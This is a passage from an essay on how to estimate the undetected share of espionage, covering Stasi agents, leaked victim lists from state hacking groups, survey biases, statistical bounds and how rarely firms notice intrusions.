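Dividing the number of investigations in the 1990s by the number of agents still working in the late 1980s would not give West Germany's detection rate. West Germany usually arrested the agents it identified, so almost all those still working had escaped detection, and the detected share of them would be close to zero however good its counter-intelligence was. The investigations followed the collapse of East Germany and reflect what the authorities learned afterwards. Both figures are about 3,000 by coincidence.

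The detection share should be calculated from everyone who ever worked as an agent, but estimates of that total differ by a factor of up to 2.5. If West Germany had exposed 1,000 agents before 1989 (an invented figure), the share would be 8% with Herbstritt's total of 12,000 and between 3% and 5% with Fischer's. Herbstritt's total seems more plausible because it implies longer service. If about 3,000 agents were at work at any time over 40 years, they served ten years on average with a total of 12,000, but only four with Fischer's upper figure of 30,000. Müller-Enbergs found that long service was common, at least in the HVA. Of its West German agents, 37% had served more than ten years, nearly one in seven more than 20, and 3% more than 30.

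These figures can also be used to estimate roughly how many agents West Germany could have removed. If 10% of agents left each year for any reason, a network of steady size would have about 35% with more than ten years' service, 12% with more than 20 and 4% with more than 30, which is close to the real figures. With some 1,500 agents in place, about 150 would have left each year. West Germany therefore can't have been removing much more than one agent in ten annually, and the true rate was lower because agents also retired, lost their access or gave up. The estimate would be too low if the HVA had been recruiting fewer people over time, and it leaves out agents whom counter-intelligence had identified but left in place.

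The number of departures caused by exposure is unknown. If it was 15 of the 150, the detection share was about 10%, and if it was 75, about 50%. The number can't be determined from official statistics. When members of parliament asked the German government how many spies it had exposed since 1960, it replied that the federal prosecutor has figures only from 2010 onwards (Deutscher Bundestag, 2023). West German police opened 10,000 to 15,000 state-security investigations a year, according to Statewatch's *Germany*, but these also covered terrorism, sabotage and offences at demonstrations.

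Müller-Enbergs writes that HVA officers who defected to the West did enormous damage to the HVA's operations and led to the exposure of agents. A single defection could therefore raise the share of agents detected for a whole period without any victim having become more alert, so even a complete list of exposed agents would need careful reading.

These sources are not enough to calculate what share of Stasi agents were detected. Historians could estimate it by drawing a random sample of agents from the Stasi's records and looking for each one in West German counter-intelligence files from before 1989. *Der Deutsche Bundestag 1949 bis 1989 in den Akten des Ministeriums* (2013), a report that the Stasi archive prepared for parliament, points to security agencies' files as a way to find out how much counter-intelligence knew.

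### What the files show about members of parliament

That report also shows that a spy service's own records can be used to estimate how many agents there were, even without knowing what share were detected. Researchers checked all 2,190 people who sat in the West German parliament between 1949 and 1989 against "Rosenholz", a set of HVA index cards with basic details of about 280,000 people. They concluded that nine members had knowingly worked for the HVA or its predecessors. In another eleven cases, the cards suggested a long flow of information, but the surviving files were too thin to show whether the member had knowingly cooperated. If the files are complete enough, between 0.4% and 0.9% of members were agents. A victimization survey could not have produced this estimate, because parliament did not know who all the agents were.

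Eight of the nine names were public before 2013, but the share detected was not necessarily eight in nine. Much of the information came out only after East Germany collapsed, and the report does not specify which of the nine people West German counter-intelligence had identified while they were active.

A careless reading of the cards would have greatly overstated the number of informants. A parliamentary motion of 2008 claimed that the Stasi had registered 43 members of the 1969–72 parliament as informants. The archive had found far fewer such registrations, and it thought at most five of these members had knowingly worked for the Stasi. The HVA often registered politicians under the file of an acquaintance whom it wanted to use against them. In 1959 the Stasi opened one file on the future chancellor Willy Brandt, under the code name "Pfeiffer", for a planned smear campaign against him.

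The cards also have gaps. Gedenkbibliothek's *Deutschland einig Spitzelland* (2011), a report of a lecture by Müller-Enbergs, explains that the filmed copies end in January 1988 and that surnames beginning with La, Le and Li are missing. The missing surnames have little effect on a detection share, since there is no reason to expect that West Germany caught people with those names at a different rate. The destruction of the HVA's files is more serious. Herbstritt notes that the criminal cases of the 1990s filled some of the gaps, but only for people the authorities had identified.

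### Victim lists from attackers' servers

Hackers keep records too, and investigators sometimes obtain them. In 2009, researchers in Canada gained access to the control servers of a spy network they called GhostNet and counted 1,295 infected computers in 103 countries. At least one victim, the Dalai Lama's office, had suspected spying and asked the researchers for help. In 2011, the security company McAfee published an analysis of logs dating back to 2006 from another control server. The company identified more than 70 organisations that had been broken into, one of them for 28 months, and saw signs of many others it could not name.

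Such logs are better evidence of an intrusion than an index card, because an infected computer contacts the server automatically. But one organisation may have many infected computers, and one computer can appear under several internet addresses, so researchers have to combine entries before they can count victims. Neither investigation published how many victims had already noticed the intrusion.

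### The i-Soon leak and later leaks

In February 2024, someone posted more than 500 files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for the country's police and intelligence services. The files included contracts, staff chats, sales material and samples of stolen data. *The Washington Post* reported that one spreadsheet listed 80 foreign targets that the company appeared to have breached. The stolen data included 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration records and three terabytes of call logs from the South Korean telephone company LG Uplus. Nobody has published a count of how many of the 80 targets knew about the breaches before the leak.

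i-Soon had reason to exaggerate in its sales material. Payment records would be more reliable, since a customer who paid for the contents of an inbox had probably seen some of them. American prosecutors, who charged eight of its employees in March 2025, said that the company asked for between $10,000 and $75,000 per hacked inbox.

If spies exaggerate in their records, the detection share comes out too low, because victims can't notice intrusions that never happened. If victims knew of 20 out of 100 listed intrusions, the share is 20%. If 30 of the 100 were invented, the share is 20 out of 70, or 29%. East German intelligence had a similar problem. According to Müller-Enbergs, its reports partly reflected what the minister wanted to hear. But the archive's report on parliament found the Stasi's records generally reliable.

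Press reports about a November 2025 leak, reportedly from the Chinese security company Knownsec, again described a list of 80 foreign targets, with 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration records and three terabytes of LG Uplus call logs. Perhaps both companies had the same data, or perhaps someone confused the two leaks. In either case, a researcher who added the lists together would count the same victims twice.

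More is known about the victims in a third leak. In August 2025, two hackers published files in the magazine *Phrack* that they had taken from the computer of someone they believed to be a North Korean government hacker. The files contained evidence of access to South Korean government systems. That October, South Korea's intelligence service confirmed that intruders had been able to get into the government's internal document system from September 2022 to July 2025, which means the government failed to notice them for almost three years. The service said it discovered the intrusion in July, but the two hackers say they began warning South Korean authorities before they published, so their warnings may have contributed to the discovery. The service also said it could not be sure that North Korea was responsible.

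### Asking the victims on the list

A leaked list from the intruders' own files could support a better study than any yet published, because researchers could use it to test whether victims notice crimes. The reverse record checks in San Jose and Baltimore drew their samples from police files, so they could not test this.

Researchers would ask each organisation on the list whether it had found the intrusion before the leak. If it said yes, they would ask for a dated document, such as an incident report, because an embarrassed company could otherwise claim to have known all along. Suppose 60 of 80 organisations answer and 15 of those had known. The detection share among them is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 37%. If all 20 that did not answer had also known, the share for the whole list would be 44%, and if none had, it would be 19%.

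Researchers would have to be careful about applying the result to other intruders. A service that leaves a control server open or lets someone copy its files is probably careless in other ways, so its victims may have been more likely to notice the intrusion than a more careful service's victims. Most of what is known about the Stasi concerns human agents, who worked under unusually favourable conditions. They shared a language with their targets, many had relatives across the border, and 54% of the HVA's informants in West Germany gave ideological reasons for spying. An engineer who passes on documents that he is allowed to read may leave no trace, while someone who copies them over a network usually leaves at least a log entry. But the engineer can spy on only one employer at a time, and a hacker can break into dozens of companies using the same server. If one company finds that server,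 investigators may identify all the other victims within days, and the campaign's detection share can jump from almost nothing to nearly 100%.

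## The case for giving a range or no number

Every method described so far depends on a figure that nobody has measured for espionage, such as the share of intrusions that firms notice or the share that a search team would find. Sceptics give different reasons for not guessing this figure. Some hold that there is no single hidden total to estimate. Others think the total exists but cannot be estimated from present data, or that it would be of little use. A more moderate group would publish a range, along with the assumptions behind it.

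### Crime figures as the work of institutions

The first objection comes from sociology. In *A Note on the Uses of Official Statistics*, Kitsuse and Cicourel (1963) distinguished the process that leads people to break rules from the process by which an organisation records them in its statistics, and argued that a crime rate measures the second. They mainly criticised Robert Merton, who had called official figures unreliable because layers of error lie between actual and recorded offences. In their view, his criticism assumes that an act is deviant whether or not anyone treats it as such, so an act the police do not define as an offence isn't missing from police figures, because those figures describe only what the police do.

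Cicourel was then studying two communities in southern California, each with about 100,000 people. By November 1962, one had 3,200 suspected or confirmed cases of juvenile delinquency and the other had about 8,000, even though the first had slightly more people and more adult crime. The first community had two juvenile officers and the second had five, so each had about 1,600 cases per officer. The equal caseloads suggest that staffing determined the number of cases, although the second community may have hired more officers because it had more delinquents.

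A milder version of the argument is that offenders, the citizens who report them and the police who respond jointly produce a crime rate. Wheeler (1967), in *Criminal Statistics*, gives the example of Los Angeles, where one expert had attributed the high rate of known offences to an efficient police force rather than to unusually criminal residents. Biderman and Reiss extended the point to victim surveys, which also depend on an institution's definitions and procedures.

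Espionage figures are especially open to this criticism. At a conference in November 2010, American companies told the government that they saw little difference between ordinary cybercrime and spying by intelligence services. The companies wanted to limit the damage, while government agencies wanted to know who was responsible. A company could therefore record a break-in as a malware case while an agency recorded the same break-in as espionage.

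An institution can also withhold figures. Los (2026), in *The democratic function of victim surveys*, reports that the Polish police pay for a yearly survey of about 17,000 people but have not published the results since 2016. Los proposes making victim surveys public as a check on the police. Security agencies have even more control over figures on espionage, because outsiders cannot inspect their files and few other sources exist.

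This argument allows that the intrusions are real. Kitsuse and Cicourel stated explicitly that they did not deny the factual basis of the behaviour. A foreign service that has copied a chip design has the design, whatever the victim calls the incident. Wheeler also accepted that the law defines burglary and arson far more precisely than doctors define mental illness. The argument does show that asking for "the number of state intrusions" is incomplete without a definition of intrusion. SolarWinds, for example, has two possible counts, about 110 and 18,000. But if a researcher specifies what to count, such as firms from whose networks a foreign service copied files in 2026, that number exists even if no institution has recorded it.

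### How one answer can change a national total

A statistical objection applies mainly to estimates of losses. Florêncio and Herley (2011) point out in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few victims suffer most of them. Wealth is similar. The richest 1% of American households own about a third of the country's wealth, so in a random sample of 1,000 households, about ten would hold a third of the total. Cybercrime losses can be even more concentrated. Among complaints that a US reporting centre passed to law enforcement, the average loss was $5,580 and the median was $575.

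Mistakes in such data do not cancel out, because a victim who lost €100,000 can understate the loss by at most €100,000 but can overstate it by any amount. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 of a country's 100,000 firms, each firm in the sample represents 100. Twenty of the sampled firms have lost a total of €2 million.

| Answers | Total in the sample | National estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 firms answer correctly | €2 million | €200 million |
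| One victim hides a loss of €100,000 | €1.9 million | €190 million |
| All 20 victims hide their losses | €0 | €0 |
| One firm without a loss claims €10 million | €12 million | €1.2 billion |

One false answer in 1,000 makes the estimate six times as high. The firm that gave it may have honestly mistaken a competitor's similar product for a stolen design and reported all the sales it had hoped to make as losses.

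Errors on this scale have occurred in real surveys. In 1983 a single incorrectly recorded answer added $1 trillion, or 10%, to an estimate of American household wealth. In a 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission, researchers discarded two answers that would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, more than tripling it. One respondent had tried to report a $999,999 theft of intellectual property as identity theft. The commission's estimates for 2004, 2006 and 2008 were $47 billion, $15.6 billion and $54 billion, but the crime probably did not fall by two-thirds and then rise again.

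Florêncio and Herley concluded that no one should have any faith in the existing surveys of cybercrime losses. That is too strong for surveys that only count victims, because one false answer in a sample of 1,000 firms changes the rate by only 0.1 percentage points. But false answers still matter when the crime is rare. If 1% of firms have had an intrusion and 1% of the others wrongly report one, about half of the reported cases are false.

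Researchers can partly address the problem with losses by publishing the median as well as the average, checking the largest claims, and questioning more of the respondents with the most to lose. The American wealth survey supplemented a random sample of 3,824 households with 438 from much richer groups. A survey of espionage could likewise include every large chip designer. None of these steps would reveal losses that a firm hasn't noticed. One exaggerated claim could still push an estimate up while most victims' ignorance of their losses pulls it down, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

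### Estimates since 2011

Sceptics can also point out that past estimates differ widely. In October 2011 the US Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2011) reported to Congress that academic estimates of yearly losses from economic espionage varied too much to be meaningful, from $2 billion to $400 billion or more. The upper figure was about equal to total US spending on research and development in 2008, which was $398 billion, or 2.8% of GDP.

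Part of the spread arose because information is hard to price. One industrial company told the office that it valued attempted thefts by adding up the salaries, supplies and other costs of developing the secrets. American civil courts instead use lost profits or the royalties the owner could have charged, which can give a much higher figure. Some stolen information, such as a company's talking points for a meeting with a foreign firm, has no obvious price.

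Estimates of how often incidents happen varied even more. *Reviewing Estimates of Cybercrime Victimisation and Cyber Risk Likelihood* (Woods and Walter, 2022) reviewed 48 studies and found yearly rates from 0.21% to 66%, with the highest more than 300 times the lowest. The studies did not all measure the same thing, so the range is not a margin of error for any one rate.

Work published in 2025 and 2026 has not narrowed the spread. The two German surveys discussed earlier put the share of firms with a definite incident at 8.9% over five years and 67% in one year. Estimates of losses also differ widely. Bitkom's lower figure for Germany, €211 billion, is nearly 5% of GDP, a larger share than the top of the 2011 American range. Australia's estimated direct losses, about A$4.1 billion, are roughly 0.15% of GDP. Bitkom covers a much wider range of crimes, but nobody can say how much of the thirtyfold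 difference this explains.

Woods and Walter nevertheless rejected giving up on measurement. One reply to the sceptics is that questions about a narrow outcome, such as a ransom payment, get steadier answers than questions about "incidents", because respondents have less to interpret. This is sensible but not always enough. The German surveys disagreed just as badly about digital theft of business data, at 1.9% and 30%. Narrower questions cannot correct for a skewed sample or a respondent who doesn't know what happened, and secret copying is harder to observe than a ransom payment.

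### Whether a total would be useful

Peter Reuter, a leading scholar of money laundering, made the strongest case for giving no number. In a 2013 chapter, quoted at length in *Are Dark Number Estimates of Crime Feasible and Useful?* (Ferwerda 2023), he argued that knowing how much money criminals launder "serves no important policy purpose". Controls on money laundering are meant to reduce the crimes behind it, such as drug dealing and corruption. If agencies had to reduce the volume of laundered money instead, they would go after the easiest cases. Reuter also saw no prospect of a credible method and called the search for a total a distraction.

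Ferwerda replies that governments need some idea of a problem's size to set priorities and judge whether their policies work. Even a rough estimate can show whether a problem costs millions or billions, although Ferwerda concedes that current estimates of money laundering are too imprecise to test policies. Better methods take time to develop. Attempts to measure unemployment in the United States began around 1880, but researchers had no widely accepted techniques until the late 1930s.

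Statisticians could improve unemployment figures by asking better questions because people know whether they have a job. Asking firms better questions won't reveal intrusions they never noticed, so the comparison with unemployment is less encouraging for espionage than it looks.

Reuter's argument about usefulness is also weaker for espionage, because the intrusions are harmful in themselves and not just a sign of other crimes. In *The Scope of the Problem*, a comment on the 2011 American report, Segal points out that companies struggle to justify expensive security when nobody knows how large the losses are. But a national loss total would not help them much, because they need the rate of intrusions at similar firms.

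### Ranges under stated assumptions

Researchers can publish the full range of values compatible with their data. Economists call this partial identification, and they call the limits of the range bounds. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) contrasts it with "incredible certitude", the habit of publishing exact figures that rest on assumptions too strong to defend. If researchers assume nothing about the missing cases, the range is as wide as the share of cases missing.

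Suppose a survey approaches 1,000 firms, and 600 take part while 400 refuse. Thirty participants report a state intrusion in the past year, and we assume all 30 are right. If the crime were burglary, researchers could also believe the 570 firms that said no. They would lack answers only from the 400 that refused, so the share of victims would be between 3% (none of the 400) and 43% (all of them). With espionage, some or all of the 570 may have missed an intrusion. Researchers know the truth about only 30 firms, so the range runs from 3% to 100%. Surveying 100,000 firms would reduce sampling error but would not narrow this range.

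Assumptions narrow the range. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions above it unless it replaces one with something stricter.

| Added assumption | Share of firms with an intrusion |
|---|---|
| None about firms that refused or said no | 3–100% |
| At least one in five affected participants knows | 3–55% |
| Firms that refused have at most twice the participants' rate | 3–35% |
| Firms that refused have the same rate as participants | 5–25% |
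| At most half of affected participants know | 10–25% |
| Exactly one in four affected participants knows | 20% |

The second row assumes that at least one in five affected participants knows of the intrusion, so the 30 reports represent at most 150 affected firms. Adding all 400 firms that refused gives an upper limit of 550, or 55%. In the third row, at most half of those 400 have had an intrusion, because the rate among participants is at most 25%. Adding these 200 firms to the 150 gives an upper limit of 350, or 35%.

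The last row is the least credible, though it looks the most informative, because nobody knows that exactly one in four firms notices an intrusion. A reader who rejects that assumption can move up the table to the nearest row whose assumptions seem reasonable. A single published figure of 20% would not allow this. The ranges leave out sampling error, which is considerable here. The 5% of participants that reported an intrusion has a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points, which grows to nearly nine points when the 5% is multiplied by five to get the 25%.

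Even for ordinary crime, weak assumptions leave a wide range. *Partial Identification of the Dark Figure of Crime with Survey Data* applies the method to the Crime Survey for England and Wales, allowing for respondents who invent or misremember crimes as well as those who hide them. The dark figure ranges from 0 to 0.774 under weak assumptions and from 0.351 to about 0.41 under stronger ones.

Some assumptions are easier to defend than others. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) applied the method early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when most people had not been tested. The paper set limits on what share of infections the tests caught and on how the people tested differed from everyone else. It did not limit what share of people with a negative test were infected, because that depends on how common the infection is, the quantity being estimated.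 The resulting ranges were still narrow enough to rule out a death rate as low as flu's. A researcher studying espionage should likewise set limits on what share of intruders a search would find, which planted intrusions can help to measure, and avoid guessing how many apparently clean firms have an intruder.

Whether bounds are too wide to be useful, as critics usually complain, depends on the decision. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers in 1953 and dropped them because they were often very conservative. But suppose an intrusion would cost a firm €5 million, and a defence that halves the risk costs €200,000 a year. The defence pays for itself if the yearly risk is above 8%, so a range of 10–25% is enough to justify buying it without knowing the exact rate.

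With a range of 3–35%, the firm can't tell whether the defence is worth buying, but it can compare its possible mistakes. If it buys the defence and the risk is only 3%, it loses €125,000 a year. If it doesn't buy and the risk is 35%, it misses out on net savings of €675,000 a year. Under the minimax regret rule, the firm picks the option whose worst mistake is smaller, so it buys the defence. But the cost of an intrusion is usually uncertain too. If it could be anywhere from €1 million to €5 million, the defence would save between €50,000 and €625,000 a year even with the narrower risk range of 10–25%, and the firm can no longer be sure that it is worth €200,000.

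## Do firms know when they have been spied on?

Much of the disagreement between the three positions concerns the awareness rate *a*, which limits how much of the dark figure a survey of firms can find. Comparing the survey with police records can't reveal this rate, no matter how many firms take part.

### Why surveys and police records cannot reveal awareness

If firms answer honestly, dividing the police total, *C* = *Narq*, by the survey total, *S* = *Na*, removes *a*, as it did for household crime. No other calculation with these two totals can recover it. Choose any other awareness rate above zero and up to 1, and call it *a*′. If the true number of intrusions were *S*/*a*′, the survey would find

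(*S*/*a*′) × *a*′ = *S*

and the police would record *S* × *rq* = *C*, exactly as before. Every awareness rate therefore fits the two totals equally well, as long as *N* changes to match.

The table shows this for a survey that finds 90 intrusions when the police have recorded 45.

| Awareness rate | True number of intrusions | Survey finds | Police record | Firms miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 45 | 10 |
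| 50% | 180 | 90 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 45 | 810 |

In every row, the police have recorded half of what firms noticed. Asking firms whether they reported each intrusion would separate *r* from *q* but not reveal *a*. Repeating the survey a year later would add a new total but also a new unknown number of intrusions. Even if *a* stayed the same, the surveys would support only comparisons between years, as with Quetelet's constant ratio.

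The totals set a weak lower limit on the share of affected firms that know. If the 90 are separate firms in a population of 1,000, that share is at least 9%, because at most 1,000 firms can have had an intrusion.

The proof assumes the authorities learn of intrusions only from victims. A security agency that discovers intrusions itself could ask the affected firms whether they already knew, and researchers could do the same with a leaked list of victims. The answers would give an awareness rate, but only for the kind of intrusion the agency can detect.

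### Copying leaves nothing missing

A burgled family finds out about the crime because something is gone, and ransomware victims find out because the attackers must reveal the attack to demand a ransom. In 2025, victims first learned of the attack from the attackers in 44% of ransomware cases, according to the executive edition of the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates intrusions for its clients.

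Spies have an incentive to keep their thefts secret. Stolen information is often worth less once the owner knows it was taken, because the owner can change a password or abandon a negotiating position.

In 2023, a Chinese espionage group known as Storm-0558 read the email of senior American officials using a signing key stolen from Microsoft. Microsoft uses such keys to prove that a user has logged in, so anyone with a copy can forge that proof. The original key remained in place and kept working. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, although it had drawn up 46 hypotheses. After Microsoft cancelled the key, the intruders almost immediately started sending deceptive emails to regain access to the same mailboxes. If Microsoft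 had known about the theft on the day it happened, it could have cancelled the key before anyone used it.

A family can tell it has been burgled because things are missing, even if it never prepared for a burglary, but a firm has evidence that its information was copied only if it set up a way to record copying beforehand.

### Who discovers an intrusion first

External notification means that a firm learns of an intrusion from an outsider, such as a government agency or a security company. Of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, victims discovered 52% themselves, outsiders told them about 34%, and the attackers announced 14%. Spies seldom announce themselves, so the first two figures are more relevant here. Excluding the intrusions that attackers announced, firms discovered 60% themselves and learned of 40% from outsiders, compared with an even split a year earlier.

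The full edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) has figures back to 2011, when firms learned of 94% of intrusions from someone else (attackers included). That share fell to 38% in 2017, rose to 63% in 2022 and was 48% in 2025. The share that firms discovered themselves rose between 2024 and 2025, which may mean that they got better at detection or that outsiders told them about fewer cases.

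None of these percentages is an awareness rate, because Mandiant cannot investigate an intrusion that nobody has discovered. They can still be used to work out which awareness rates are possible. Suppose firms discover a share *i* of intrusions unaided, and outsiders tell them about a share *g* of the rest. The ratio of firms' own discoveries to outsiders' warnings is then

*i* / ((1 − *i*) × *g*) = 52/34

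The table solves this for different values of *g*.

| Of the intrusions firms miss, outsiders tell them about | Firms discover unaided | Firms know about in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 50% | 43% | 72% |
| 10% | 13% | 22% |
| 2% | 3% | 5% |

The last column shows the awareness rate that matters for a survey, since a firm can report an intrusion however it learned of it. Mandiant's figures are compatible with almost any value of this rate, but they suggest that firms discover at most about 60% of intrusions unaided, even if outsiders tell them about every one they miss. This assumes that Mandiant's cases are typical of discovered intrusions. The limit would be too low if many firms that find an intruder themselves deal with it without hiring Mandiant. For espionage alone it is probably too high, because Mandiant's figures also cover criminals, many of whom make less effort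 to hide.

### How often governments warn victims

Government figures give some idea of how *g* might vary. The Australian Signals Directorate, a signals intelligence agency, warned organisations of possible malicious activity more than 4,400 times in the year to June 2026, almost 80% more than the year before. Martin (2026) reports in *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* that these warnings helped victims identify more than 360 incidents. In May, for example, the agency alerted 340 organisations to flaws in a program for managing websites, and more than 60 of them turned out to have had an incident. Without the alert, some of those organisations might have reported no incident in a survey.

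ASD's cyber security centre responded to 1,524 incidents over the same year, according to Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026). If all 360 were among them, warnings would account for roughly a quarter, but the two figures may not cover the same incidents. Neither figure is limited to activity by foreign states.

Agencies also know about attacks they never tell the victim about. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in 2023 that it had ended up warning only about 2% of the organisations it detected being attacked. Some recipients thought the warning was a scam, so even a warned firm may remain unaware.

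The same organisation can miss some incidents and fail to report others. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) notified Australian government bodies of possible malicious activity 223 times in 2025. Only 35% of these bodies said they had reported at least half of the incidents they saw on their networks in 2024. A confidential survey could find the incidents they saw and didn't report, but not those they failed to notice and were never warned about.

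### Two campaigns that most victims missed

The 2023 email thefts show how much detection can depend on one organisation's preparations. The US State Department had paid for a premium Microsoft licence that included a log of access to mailboxes. Its staff had written a custom rule, called "Big Yellow Taxi", to search this log for unusual activity. On 16 June the rule set off several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had produced false alarms before, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

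Microsoft then identified 21 other affected organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that only Microsoft could have identified most of the victims. Customers without the premium licence had no access to the log that had alerted the State Department. Even the department missed one of its compromised accounts, which it learned about only from a server that investigators had seized.

If the State Department was the only organisation that noticed, the awareness rate was one in 22, or under 5%. This is weaker evidence than 22 separate intrusions would be, because all the victims depended on the same provider. Microsoft also cancelled the key within weeks, so some of the other 21 might have noticed later if the campaign had continued.

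Microsoft's own failure to notice is more informative about technology firms. It employs many security specialists, yet it did not learn that someone was using its key until a government department called about strange log-ins. The same group had also been inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, through an engineer whose device it had probably compromised before Microsoft bought the engineer's employer.

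In the second campaign, a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon broke into American telephone companies and intercepted the calls and texts of politicians and officials. GeekWire's *Microsoft credited with spotting sophisticated Chinese hack that hit telecoms* cites a *New York Times* report that the companies might still have been unaware of the breach if Microsoft's researchers had not spotted unusual activity.

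In December 2024, hundreds of organisations received warnings that Salt Typhoon might have compromised them. American agencies kept their own lists of confirmed and possible victims, and the lists did not always match, according to Defense One's *Comcast among firms likely hit by China's Salt Typhoon hackers, sources say* (2025). A warning therefore does not prove that a firm was a victim, so a survey should record warnings separately from confirmed intrusions.

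One unnamed source told Defense One that outside lawyers for two large telecom companies had instructed security staff not to look for signs of Salt Typhoon. If this is true, a manager at either company could honestly answer that the firm knew of no intrusion. Promising confidentiality would not change that answer, because the company would have no finding to disclose.

These campaigns and SolarWinds suggest that few victims of large, skilled campaigns notice them without help, but they don't show how often firms notice ordinary state intrusions. In the Swiss survey discussed earlier, no company had learned of its case from a state authority. This may mean that Swiss firms are good at noticing espionage, or only that the authorities rarely warned them.

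### Unaware victims of other crimes

Victims can miss other crimes besides espionage, such as identity theft. When someone takes out a loan in another person's name, the victim may first hear of it months later from a bank or a debt collector. The American crime survey has an occasional supplement on identity theft, which asks victims how they found out. It can count such cases because a lender that wants its money back has a reason to contact the person named on the loan. It misses people whose details a criminal has but who have not yet heard of any misuse, because they answer no.

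Firms get less help of this kind. A bank can phone a customer about a strange payment at once, but a security agency may have to protect the source of its information. More than half of ASD's individual warnings used secret intelligence that it had first cleared for release. A firm whose designs are stolen may also never see an unpaid bill or any other sign of the theft.

Fraud raises a different problem, because a victim can remember what happened without recognising it as a crime. Someone who has given money to a fake charity remembers the donation and may be pleased about it. This person would answer no to "Have you been a victim of fraud?" An interviewer could instead ask about donations to unfamiliar charities and check later whether they exist.

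The same approach could help identify espionage that firms noticed but misunderstood. A survey could ask for technical details of malicious software that a firm removed, thinking it was an ordinary infection, and specialists could compare these details with the known tools of foreign intelligence services. It could also ask whether a research partner had requested data outside the agreed project.

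To see how much this could achieve, split the awareness rate into two parts:

*a* = share noticed × share of noticed incidents recognised as intrusions

If firms notice 40% of intrusions and recognise a quarter of those as espionage, *a* is 10%. A survey that asked perfect questions about what firms have seen could raise the share it finds to 40%. It would still miss the other 60%, because firms can't describe intrusions they didn't notice.

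### What a survey can still ask

Surveys can also collect information about how likely a firm is to notice an intrusion, but the German IAB survey did not. It listed several kinds of incident and let establishments tick "suspicion" or "attack" for each, or a single box for neither. A firm that had searched its network thoroughly and found nothing would tick the same box as one that had never looked. The survey asked for the year of the last attack, but not who discovered it or when. Glitz and colleagues note that many businesses may not know they have been targets.

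This affects how to read the survey's other results. Large establishments reported attacks more often than small ones, perhaps because spies prefer them or because they have more people watching their networks. Among affected establishments, 41.8% named the IT department as a target, but only 13.4% of those with research activities named their research department. Intruders may have gone mainly for IT, or IT staff may have been the most likely to notice an attack.

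Three additions would make the answers more useful. For each incident, the survey should ask who discovered it and when the intrusion and the discovery happened. It should also ask every firm, including those reporting no incident, which systems it logs and how long it keeps the records. Mandiant found that intruders using a program called BRICKSTORM had stayed in networks for an average of 393 days, far longer than the 90 days for which firms commonly keep logs. The intruders also hid on equipment that cannot run standard detection software, so good logs from employees' laptops would not be enough to find them. Finally, the survey should ask whether anyone has searched for intruders in the past year, what they looked for, and whether a warning prompted the search.

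Suppose 1,000 firms take part in such a survey. Of the 200 that keep a year of logs and have searched them, 40 (20%) report a state intrusion. Of the other 800, 16 (2%) do. The ordinary survey result would be 56 firms, or 5.6%. If both groups were equally likely to be victims, at least 160 of the other 800 (20%) would also have had an intrusion, and the total would be at least 200 firms.

That assumption is doubtful, because firms often search when they have reason to think they are targets. If the other 800 firms were only half as likely as those that searched to have had an intrusion, the minimum would be 120 firms. Provided that the 40 reports are correct, both figures are minimums, because even a good search misses some intruders. The questions do not measure the awareness rate, but they let researchers tell an uninformative "no" from a more credible one.

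### Why firms that look harder report more

Suppose a firm suffers ten intrusions in a year and notices two of them. It then buys better defences and hires people to watch its network. The next year it suffers five intrusions and notices four. It can report twice as many intrusions although it suffered half as many, because its awareness rate rose fourfold, from 20% to 80%. Reports increase whenever the awareness rate grows by a larger factor than the number of intrusions falls.

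A survey taken in mid-June 2023 would have been similarly distorted. The State Department, which had the best detection, would have reported an intrusion into its email and looked like the only victim, because the other organisations losing messages to the same group would have reported none.

National figures have the same problem. ASD recorded about a fifth more attacks in the year to June 2026 than in the year before, and thought this "likely" reflected better awareness and reporting. Its own warnings may therefore have contributed to the rise in recorded attacks. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing only firms with similar logs and search habits, and by publishing both the share of firms that searched and the share that found something. They should not rank named firms by reported intrusions, because a firm could then improve its position by not looking.

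## Do discovered intrusions resemble undiscovered ones?

Anyone who extrapolates from known intrusions has to assume that unknown ones resemble them in some way. The assumption may be about who is responsible for the intrusions, how long they last, or how many unknown ones there are for each known one, and it can hold for one of these and fail for another.

### Which attacks are slow to surface

Political scientists who study cyber conflict rely mostly on public reports of attacks. In *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, Oppenheimer (2024) points out that they usually either ignore unreported attacks or assume that the reported ones are representative. To test that assumption, Oppenheimer took existing datasets of cyberattacks by or against the governments of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United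 Kingdom and the United States). Oppenheimer then added when each attack took place, when the media first reported it, who carried it out and what techniques they used.

Oppenheimer then analysed the delays with survival models, which statisticians use to study the time until an event, such as a patient's death. Here the models estimate how the chance that a secret attack becomes public varies with its features. The delay depended on whether the attacker was a state and on whether the attack targeted the confidentiality of information (by copying it), its integrity (by altering it) or its availability (by blocking access to it). For example, when activists block a website, its users notice at once and the activists often claim responsibility.

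Oppenheimer argues that the missing attacks probably resemble the reported ones that took longest to surface. If so, they are the least likely to come from non-state attackers or to target availability, and states carry out a larger share of hidden attacks than of known ones. This casts doubt on research that uses the public record to infer that states hold back in cyberspace.

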